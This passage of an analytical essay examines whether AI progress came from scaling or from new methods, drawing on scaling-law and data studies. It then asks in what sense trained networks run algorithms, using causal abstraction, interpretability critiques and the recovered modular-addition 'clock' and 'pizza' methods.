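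Almost no other change tested had this effect. A transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, and changing the optimizer also made little difference to the exponent. These newer components and optimizers reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every scale, at least over the range of the experiments.

### How big a model, and how much text?

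The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake. A common approximation puts the compute for training a language model at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so a larger model has to train on less text if the compute budget is fixed.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into model size. With 100 times as much compute, they would make the model about 29 times as large and use about 3.5 times as much training text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow equally, by about tenfold each for the same increase in compute, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the experiments, a count of the model's weights that left some out, and a warm-up period that did not change with the length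 of training.

Assuming that DeepMind's curves are right, Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much the mistake reduced training efficiency. It gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 7 at 10²³. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

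It is not clear how many labs actually followed the 2020 rule, so 3.7 is what they would have gained if they had.

### Where the 88% comes from

Gundlach and colleagues then extended all the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model. Moving from the LSTM to a transformer with the 2020 balance gives a 352-fold gain. Correcting the balance gives a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else gives about 2.6-fold. Multiplying the unrounded factors gives 3,360.

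They attribute 88% of this to the two gains that grow with scale:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

A factor of 3,360 is about 11.7 doublings, of which the transformer supplies 8.5, the corrected balance 1.9, and all the other inventions together about 1.4. The factor of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokens, many small inventions or an error in their exponents could explain the difference. Epoch AI quoted a gain of more than 20,000 based on an earlier version of their paper, but that figure was for 10²³ FLOP.

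If these figures are right, the progress can't be divided into separate shares for hardware and new methods. At the small scale of the ablations, the tested changes and mixture of experts together gave a gain of about 16-fold, or four doublings. The other 7.7 doublings required both the new methods and the compute. A lab that kept using LSTMs would have got much less out of the same computers, and a lab running a transformer on a 2012 computer would have gained little.

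This also makes it harder to tell how fast methods have been improving. Compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so an advantage that grows with compute will appear to grow with time. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers, all with mixture of experts. These models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of transformers without mixture of experts.

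### How far can small experiments go?

The largest of these experiments took around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure depends on extending the curves to tens of thousands of times more compute. Small errors in the exponents therefore have a large effect. If the curves are anchored at 10¹⁶ FLOP, changing the gap between the exponents by up to 25% either way moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. If the curves aren't anchored to the measurements at all, the range is 17 to 2.16 million.

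The curves fit the measured points very closely. The main risk is that better settings would have given the LSTM a steeper curve, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. For example, Gundlach and colleagues switched off dropout, a standard setting in the older literature, after it made a small LSTM clearly worse. Transformer exponents also vary between studies. DeepMind, which used different text and split it into tokens differently, got 0.154, compared with 0.093 here. That difference is more than twice the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents.

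Other research gives mixed support. Two teams, working on language and on speech, found steeper scaling curves for transformers than for LSTMs or proposed that the gain depends on scale, while two others found that changing the architecture or optimizer hardly affects the exponent. The claim that most of the measured gain came from two changes is better supported than the total, because it held in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried. I would not rely much on the 3,360-fold figure, but a several hundredfold gain from the transformer at modern scale seems plausible.

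### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

Some of the fastest rates of "algorithmic progress" don't describe training. Byrnes compares three well-known figures that seem to agree. Ho's team estimates that training efficiency improves about 3-fold a year, Dario Amodei guesses about 4-fold, and another paper led by Gundlach finds that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about 3-fold a year, not counting savings from cheaper hardware. Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence.

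He attributes the falling cost of running models mostly to distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute. As the best large models improve, smaller and smaller copies can reach any given standard. But somebody has to train the large model first, so the low cost of running the copy does not show that the ability has become less expensive to develop.

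Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some hardware progress twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time. It then buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers this to 40%. Its engineers rewrite the software and get back to 60%. Their work has raised utilization by a factor of 1.5, but an outsider would see only that the company bought more compute and used it as well as before.

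Byrnes estimates that, leaving aside the transformer, the corrected balance and better data, improvements to the core learning method have saved less than a factor of 10 in compute since 2018, or around 30% a year. He says he has no experience training language models and relies heavily on Gundlach's results, so his estimate does not independently confirm them.

### Better data

Gundlach's experiments all used the same collection of web text and measured loss on that kind of text. Better training data may reduce this loss only slightly while greatly improving a model's answers to math questions.

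Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the progress came from data. Qwen3, a Chinese model, performs vastly better than Meta's older Llama 2, although in his view their architectures and training set-ups are practically identical. Millidge credits Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3's data included huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. AI companies also pay experts to write out questions, answers and reasoning, and two of the firms that supply this work each had revenue of around $1 billion.

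Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence, and proposed an experiment combining old and new training recipes with old and new data. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran such an experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a public recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Going from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0. Going from the GPT-2 recipe to a 2025 recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

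On a logarithmic scale, data therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. However, the two gains do not simply multiply. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains (12.0 × 3.7) would give 44-fold.

The experiment also used small models, and there are reasons to expect a different split at larger sizes. Small networks have limited capacity, so they benefit a lot from careful data filtering, while large ones can absorb poorer text along with the good. Many improvements to the training recipe prevent large runs from breaking down, which doesn't help small runs. On the other hand, the experiment left out expert-written and artificial data, which Millidge considers especially important.

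Progress from better data is hard to classify as coming from either hardware or ideas. Adding more web text is a form of scaling, but people had to work out how to filter it. Some data, such as a mathematician's worked solution, also contains human knowledge of how to do the task.

### Training models to reason

The clearest recent invention is reinforcement learning on step-by-step reasoning. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding exercises. The model writes out a chain of steps before each answer, and training makes chains that end in correct answers more likely. OpenAI released o1, the first widely known model of this kind, in 2024.

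Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with 10 times more pretraining compute, though they cost more to run. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index of abilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when labs turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning.

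That timing alone can't separate the effect of the method from everything else that changed in 2024, but comparing companies helps. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when they also began improving about twice as fast. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began large-scale reasoning training later, while others credit the help that AI coding agents now give researchers, and neither explanation relies on hardware alone.

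More direct evidence comes from models that had nearly the same pretraining but different later training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss and that o3's is only slightly lower. On Anthropic's version of the index, the three models score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining loss than o3, meaning it was better at predicting text, but it scored only 137, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports.

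Scale still contributed to this. Reinforcement learning can strengthen correct answers only if the model sometimes produces them, and Millidge notes that pretrained models first had to become good enough to do so. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. Reasoning training looks like another invention that becomes more valuable as models grow, although nobody has measured how its value changes with model size, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

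### "Dominated" by algorithms

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 rule Chinchilla had corrected, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable available. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

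This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who found that most inventions save very little compute. The two accounts differ partly because the Gundlach study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, while Kaplan uses the gains from reinforcement learning to show that pretraining loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Gundlach and colleagues also found the largest gains at the largest scales, the scales at which Anthropic trains. A company training at 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore see an enormous advantage over older methods even if it had made few inventions of its own.

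Scale dependence cannot explain everything Kaplan describes, though, because the advantage of an old invention grows only if compute grows. If models become much more capable while the compute in each training run grows slowly, something else must have improved, such as the data, the reinforcement learning or the pretraining method. Epoch AI made the same point about progress in 2025 and thought better data was the most likely cause.

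Kaplan's remark about compute is also consistent with this account. Besides its final training runs, a lab needs compute to test ideas, generate artificial data and run reinforcement learning. An invention that helps only at large scale may be impossible to recognize without large experiments. Hardware can therefore limit progress even when better methods account for most of the improvement from one model to the next.

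### What remains of the first premise

Recent advances came partly from new training procedures, so the premise that they came only from scaling is false. People had to invent the transformer and reasoning training, although hardware made both far more valuable. There is good evidence that scaling produced a large share of the progress up to 2023, but Kaplan's account is evidence against this for the years since.

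Even if much of the progress came from new training methods rather than scaling, the claim about learned procedures could still hold, because a better training method usually doesn't determine what the network will learn. The transformer's design lets each token draw on earlier ones, but training finds the weights that determine which earlier words are used to work out the meaning of a pronoun. The Chinchilla correction specifies even less about what is learned, since it covers only the size of the model and the amount of training text. Similarly, a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't supply a method for finding it.

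Deep Blue's engineers, by contrast, wrote the method it used to choose its moves. An invention could explain a language model's abilities in the same way only if it contained the method for doing the task as well as a better way of learning one.

Of everything people contribute to training, data comes closest to supplying the methods a network learns. If experts write out thousands of solutions and a model learns to imitate them, it may have copied a method already in textbooks. Reasoning training leaves more room for discovery, because it rewards any chain of steps that reaches the right answer, including one that no person wrote. But it starts from a model already trained on an enormous number of human solutions, so a new ability may not come from a new method.

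## When a trained network can be said to run an algorithm

A network can gain a new ability without a new method, and in principle without any method, because it could have stored the answers. The argument's third premise, that learned procedures are algorithms, rules out stored answers. Whether the premise is true depends on what counts as an algorithm.

In a weak sense, every trained network runs an algorithm. GPT-3 produces each token by a fixed sequence of about 350 billion additions and multiplications, roughly two for each weight. A person with the weights could do the same by hand, although it would take about 11,000 years at one operation a second. But a network with random weights and a program that looks up every answer in a table also follow fixed sequences of operations, so this sense doesn't exclude any network or program.

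Treating the network's arithmetic as its algorithm also undermines the fourth premise, that nobody has identified the algorithms, because anyone who has the weights would already have every step. The argument therefore needs a stronger sense of "algorithm", in which a person can have all the weights and still not know which algorithm the network runs.

### Marr's three levels

The usual terms for discussing whether a network runs an algorithm come from the neuroscientist David Marr. In a 1982 book, he distinguished three levels of description for any system that processes information. The computational level is what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level is how it represents the information and the steps it takes from input to output. The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out those steps.

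One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it might represent numbers as decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying when necessary. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm, although the two are physically very different at the implementation level.

The levels are partly independent. A network that memorized the sum of every pair of numbers below 100 would compute the same function on those inputs as one that adds digit by digit, carrying as needed, but by a different method. The argument's third and fourth premises are about the algorithmic level, which is where kripken's "algorithms in the middle" belong.

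### Four tests

There is no agreed definition of an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, leave the notion open and rely on clear examples, such as computer programs and Turing machines. The tests below are also rough, but together they separate methods from stores of answers. A description of a network's method should:

- be much shorter than a table of the answers
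- work on inputs that did not appear in training
- consist of steps that the network reuses for many inputs
- predict what happens when somebody alters one of the steps

A multiplication table for every pair of numbers with up to ten digits would need 10²⁰ entries, while long multiplication needs only the 100 products of single digits and rules for carrying, shifting and adding.

Now suppose someone changes the entry for 7 × 8 from 56 to 54. This changes one answer in the big table, but with long multiplication, every product that involves multiplying a 7 by an 8 will be wrong, and anyone who knows the method can predict the size of each error. For example, 27 × 48 becomes 1,294 instead of 1,296, and 73 × 81 becomes 5,713 instead of 5,913.

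An algorithm can use a table, as long multiplication does for products of single digits. Long multiplication is still an algorithm because each step handles only a few digits and the steps combine. Zachary Furman, who holds that deep learning is a search for programs, treats this as the mark of computation in general. If a single step could take in the whole problem, the procedure would just be a table of answers.

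The philosopher Ned Block described the most extreme lookup table in 1981. He imagined a machine that can pass for a person in a typed conversation of limited length, because its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits within the limit. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and types the next line. Block used the machine to argue that sensible answers alone do not make a system intelligent.

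| Test | Stored products | Long multiplication | Block's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much shorter than a table of answers | No | Yes | No |
| Works on new inputs | No | Yes, for numbers of any length | No, but nothing within the time limit is new to it |
| Reuses its steps | Only the looking-up | Yes | Only the looking-up |
| Effect of altering one step or entry | One answer changes | Many answers change in a predictable way | Only conversations that reach that line change |

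No conversation within the time limit could expose Block's machine, so good behaviour on new questions doesn't establish that a system has a method. However, a system's size can show that it isn't such a machine. If a person could say any of 1,000 things at each of 20 turns, the machine would have to store about 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. GPT-3 is far too small for that, but it could still be a large collection of heuristics.

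### Swapping a value between two inputs

The tests require a description of the steps, but the steps inside a network are unlabeled. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work them out from the network's weights and internal activity. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers a formal theory of what such a description has to get right.

The theory treats an algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any program can take this form. A network is also a causal model, with a variable for the value of each unit. The network implements the algorithm if some mapping between their variables ensures that changing a value in the network has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

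Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and chimpanzees. The solver sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

A small network can do this if each object is a 0 or a 1. Two units handle the first pair. One subtracts the second object from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with 0. If the objects match, both units are at 0, and otherwise one of them is at 1. Two more units do the same for the second pair. Later units compare the results and answer "alike" or "not alike". (This is a slightly simplified version of the network in the paper.)

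To test whether the network uses the algorithm, a researcher runs it on two inputs and copies one internal value across:

| Run | Objects | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0, 0 and 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Alike |
| Input B | 1, 0 and 0, 1 | No | No | Alike |
| Input A with one value from B | 0, 0 and 1, 1 | Yes | No (copied) | Not alike |

The two units for the second pair hold 0 and 1 on input B, and both hold 0 on input A. The researcher runs the network on input A, replaces the values of these units with their values from input B, and lets the later units continue. The network now outputs "not alike", as the algorithm predicts. Without this change, inputs A and B both give "alike", so the copied values cannot just encode the final answer.

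Researchers repeat such swaps with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. For large language models, they can usually expect an approximate match at best.

Trained networks are also less tidy than this one. When Geiger and others trained a network on the puzzle by backpropagation, they found no separate groups of units that corresponded to the algorithm's variables. They did find a match after a rotation. A rotation treats the values of a layer's units as the coordinates of a point and measures that point along new axes, each of which can mix many units. The rotation becomes part of the mapping, and most of the controversy is about which mappings to allow.

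Causal abstraction makes the test of altering steps precise, but it does not replace the other tests. A table of answers is also a causal model. It has no variables between input and output, so every network that gives the right answers implements it.

### Many explanations for one network

A match would be more informative if only one algorithm could produce it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked whether this was the case in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

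They first looked for circuits, connected parts of the network that do an identifiable job, in this case the whole task. They found 85 that each gave perfect answers after they removed the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had more than 500 consistent interpretations in terms of simple logical steps. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for each. Both algorithms passed the swap test perfectly, and the search found 159 different mappings in total.

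The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. But it fell when one network had to learn several logical functions at once, at least up to four. A language model does a vast number of tasks with the same weights, so it might allow fewer interpretations than its size suggests. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large models, but think that anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear should show why.

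Several explanations can fit the same network, and how much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that works. It matters more for the argument about breakthroughs, because if a familiar algorithm and an unknown one both fit a network perfectly, the network's success is no evidence that training found the unknown one.

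### Mappings that do the work themselves

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more radical objection. It proves that if the mapping is unrestricted, practically any network implements practically any algorithm for the task.

Their proof makes five assumptions, which they consider reasonable:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
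- Different inputs always produce different values in every layer.
- Each layer can take on values that lead to any of the possible outputs.
- The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The assumption that different inputs produce different patterns in a layer is important because it means each pattern identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then compute the algorithm's variables for that input. After a swap, it can choose a pattern that makes the rest of the network produce the required output. The mapping itself runs the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the information about the input.

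The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades earlier. They argued that if implementing a program only requires some mapping from physical states to the program's states, then even a rock or a wall implements programs.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can also be learned in practice. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. When the mapping was a flexible neural network of up to eight layers, the swap test gave perfect scores even for models with random weights. Those models had learned no English, so the algorithm must have come from the mapping.

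### Which mappings to allow

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. The next layer of a network starts by computing weighted sums, so it can easily use information that lies along a straight line. In the Pythia experiment, the linear mapping's score rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, as we would expect if the test detects what the model has learned. However, some networks store information non-linearly, and a linear mapping could miss their methods.

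Linear mappings can also make a network appear to use a method that it does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) tested a Pythia model for an absurd rule that sentences with a female subject take a plural verb, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The model does not follow this rule, but the swap test indicated that it did. The mapping had combined two unrelated directions in the model's internal values, one that differed between male and female subjects and another that controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

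They found the same problem in a more plausible case, the carried 1 in addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, whereas 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If a model stores the carry as a separate value, copying that value from the second sum into the first should change the first answer to 81. A linear mapping made such swaps work in Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights that gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. But the model still got 98.8% right after they deleted the part of its activity that the mapping used, so the apparent carry was hardly necessary for getting the sums right.

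This is strong evidence but not proof, because a network can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The mapping was also slightly more flexible than a rotation, and rotations alone had failed to find the carry. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions. They conclude that passing the swap test is necessary but not sufficient for a description to be correct.

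A mapping can also be tested on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived mapping shows implementation in a minimal sense, because it lets a researcher control the network, but they deny that it always explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in cases nobody used to find the mapping. For instance, if a model has a general method for deciding whether a price lies between two numbers, that method should work for Turkish lira as well as for Canadian dollars. The flexible mappings of 2025 failed a test of this kind, scoring low when the sentences contained names that were absent from the mappings' training data.

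It also helps to require a short description, provided that it covers the mapping as well as the algorithm. A mapping that uses an eight-layer network to specify where a single yes-or-no variable is stored has a very long description. But there is no accepted rule for how much added complexity a better match justifies.

Someone looking for breakthroughs could avoid part of this dispute. A researcher who derives a new multiplication method from a network can write it as an ordinary program and test it, whether or not the network really uses it. The hard part is finding the method. The swap test starts from an algorithm that a person has already thought of, so it can only confirm a guess. Starting from circuits could reveal an unfamiliar algorithm, but the researcher may then have to choose among hundreds of interpretations.

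### Does training search for short programs?

All of these methods examine one network at a time. Furman's hypothesis, published in January 2026, gives a general reason to expect algorithms in the strong sense. It starts from an ideal learner that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. This learner considers every program that could have produced the data and favors shorter ones. No computer can carry out the full procedure, and even approximations take impossibly long. Furman suggests that deep learning achieves something similar by making small changes to a network's weights.

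Furman cites the few networks whose methods researchers have worked out, such as one that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Furman also cites a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained one image classifier on correct labels and another of the same kind on random labels. Both learned their training labels, but only the one trained on correct labels did well on new images. Furman's explanation is that training finds a short program if there is one, and otherwise falls back on something like a table. The results also fit the idea that networks learn many separate heuristics, which would likewise work on new images only if the labels followed a pattern.

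Furman also argues from the size of networks. A network that could approximate any smooth function of a million pixels would need an impossibly large number of weights, because the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Real image classifiers work with far fewer, so their task must have some special structure. He thinks the task breaks down into simple steps, and networks can represent any efficient circuit of such steps without becoming unreasonably large. If so, a compact solution exists, but that doesn't show that training finds it.

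Furman acknowledges that the evidence does not show how often networks learn such programs, whether training consistently favours simple ones, or why gradient descent would find them efficiently. He also says that clean and complete explanations of networks are very rare, though he thinks the tools may be at fault. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that ran old Atari games and learned little about how it worked, although it was certainly running programs. Messy results therefore don't rule out an underlying program in a network, but the comparison isn't evidence that there is one.

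The hypothesis also lacks a precise statement. A program either has a certain subroutine or does not, but weights are continuous, so one network can change into another by tiny steps with no obvious point at which the subroutine appears. Furman thinks a proper formulation needs a mathematical account of how programs correspond to regions of possible weights, and no such account exists yet.

Sutton's remarks about minds, and Yudkowsky and Soares's remarks about language models, suggest, on the contrary, that large networks have no compact description. This may be due more to the subject matter than to neural networks. A model that predicts text well has to know irregular verbs, the capitals of countries and the plots of novels, and no short rule generates these. Any other system with the same knowledge would also need a long description. Rewriting the network in a more familiar form doesn't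 necessarily shorten the description. Many networks can be turned into an exactly equivalent tree of yes-or-no questions, but the tree may be astronomically large.

Part of the disagreement is about what "compact" means. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, which is far smaller than Block's table of answers. But nobody can read the raw weights as a series of reusable steps or use them to predict the effect of a change without running the network.

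Furman and his opponents could also each be right about different parts of the same network. A model might add numbers by a short method and name capitals from a long list. A description of how it adds might then fit on a page, even though a full description of the model would be enormous. Premise 3 could be true of some abilities and false of others, so researchers would have to check each one separately.

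## Algorithms that researchers have recovered from trained networks

The most thorough check so far, and the strongest direct evidence that learned procedures can be algorithms, comes from work on modular addition. With a modulus of 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 4 + 5 makes 2. Researchers chose this task, which a programmer could write in one line, because it is simple enough that they could hope to explain everything a trained network does.

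### Memorizing first, generalizing later

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained small transformers (two layers and about 400,000 weights) to fill in tables, such as the sums or quotients of all pairs of numbers modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network had to learn how the symbols relate from the table entries alone.

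In the most striking run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table. Within 1,000 steps, it got almost all of that half right. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. They call this delayed generalization "grokking".

Memorized answers could explain the first 1,000 steps but not the later improvement. That improvement depended heavily on the amount of data and on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. On one task, weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other adjustments. But some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, follow a short formula that training did not find in the time allowed. On these tables the networks only memorized, even when they trained on 95% of the entries.

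The delay alone does not show that a network has found an algorithm. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui observed it in linear regression and other statistical methods that involve no neural network. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it on tables like these. Researchers have to examine a network's internals to find out what it does after the delay.

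### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered the algorithm that a one-layer transformer had learned for addition modulo 113. The network placed the numbers around a circle and added them by rotation. Going by its dimensions, it had about 226,000 weights. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and began to get the rest right after around 10,000 passes through the data.

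In a simpler example with a modulus of 7, the numbers 0 to 6 are equally spaced around a circle, starting with 0 at 0°. Adding the angles for 4 (about 206°) and 5 (about 257°) gives about 463°, which is the same position as 103°, the angle for 2. The sum wraps around without an extra step because angles repeat every 360°.

The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of the point on the circle, and proceeds as follows.

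1. Look up the coordinates of both inputs. For 4 they are (−0.90, −0.43), and for 5 they are (−0.22, −0.97).
2. Combine them into the coordinates of the sum. The cosine of a sum of angles is cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which here is 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22. A similar rule gives a sine of 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2.
3. Give each possible answer c a score, the cosine of the angle between its position and the position of the sum. The score is 1 if they coincide and lower otherwise.
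4. Do the same on other circles, where consecutive numbers are two or three places apart instead of one, and add up the scores.

If k is the number of places between consecutive numbers, the total score of an answer c is

score(c) = cos(2π(9 − c)/7) + cos(4π(9 − c)/7) + cos(6π(9 − c)/7)

with one term each for k = 1, 2 and 3.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
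| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores 3 because all three cosines equal 1. For every wrong answer the cosines partly cancel and leave −0.5.

The extra circles matter more when there are more numbers. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the answers on either side of it would score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The trained network used five circles out of a possible 56, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its two neighbours about −2.

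The network's method uses only known mathematics. The rules for adding angles are many centuries old, and mathematicians routinely use Fourier analysis to break patterns into waves of different frequencies. But using these methods to add two whole numbers is very unusual, and nothing in the training data suggested it, since the data contained only sums and their answers.

### Testing the explanation by damaging the network

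Researchers can easily see patterns in a network's weights that don't affect its performance. Nanda and colleagues therefore altered the network and measured how its loss changed from the original 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. In the table, a "frequency" is one of the possible values of k.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network with trigonometric formulas | Loss rises by 3%, accuracy stays the same |
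| Remove one of the five frequencies from the output | Loss rises sharply |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the output | Loss falls by 70% |
| Let the output depend only on the five cosines and five sines | Loss falls by half |
| Remove those ten quantities and keep the rest | Loss rises to 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so without these ten quantities the network did worse than chance. Removing the activity that the explanation leaves out improved the network's performance, which suggests that this activity was mostly noise. The network also meets all four rough tests for an algorithm. The description is short, covers sums that were not in the training data, uses the same steps for every pair, and predicts the effect of removing a step.

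Nanda and colleagues could then trace when the method had appeared. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized its training examples. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the trigonometric method formed gradually, while the error on unseen sums hardly changed. The network suddenly improved on unseen sums only after the method had formed, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

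This fits Gwern's argument that training penalizes the capacity a network uses to memorize arithmetic. Here the penalty was explicit, and the networks never generalized without weight decay or something similar. Nobody designed the trigonometric method, but people did choose the penalty that led the networks to use it instead of memorizing.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies in which networks trained on modular addition also arranged the numbers in a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a model that takes pictures of the two numbers and generates a picture of the answer.

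### Clocks and pizzas

The details of the method are less settled. Nanda's network appeared to multiply cosines and sines, which transformers can do in their attention layers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what a network does when it can't use attention this way. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with normal attention and some with attention fixed to treat all inputs alike. Both kinds learned to add perfectly. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks with normal attention used Nanda's method, which they named the clock, and that those with fixed attention used a different method, which they named the pizza.

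The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the example with a modulus of 7, the midpoint of 4 and 5 lies in the direction of 231° from the centre. The midpoint of 3 and 6, which also add up to 2, lies in the same direction. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 51°. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and each answer has its own line. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, like working out which slice of a pizza it lies on. It can do this without multiplying the inputs, because taking absolute values is enough and ordinary units can do that easily.

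The method is weak when two numbers are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The midpoint of 3 and 6, for example, is only about a fifth of the way from the centre to the edge. Networks make up for this by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

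Zhong and colleagues say the pizza method had not been described before, so it can reasonably be considered an algorithm that people first found in a trained network. But it is not a breakthrough, because it has no practical use for adding numbers.

Many of the networks in this study remain unexplained. Of the one-layer transformers that learned to add perfectly, only 34% passed a strict test for a circular arrangement. With two to four layers, the share fell to between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later work. Even on a task this simple, a successful network picked at random may use a method that no one has worked out.

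### One method or several?

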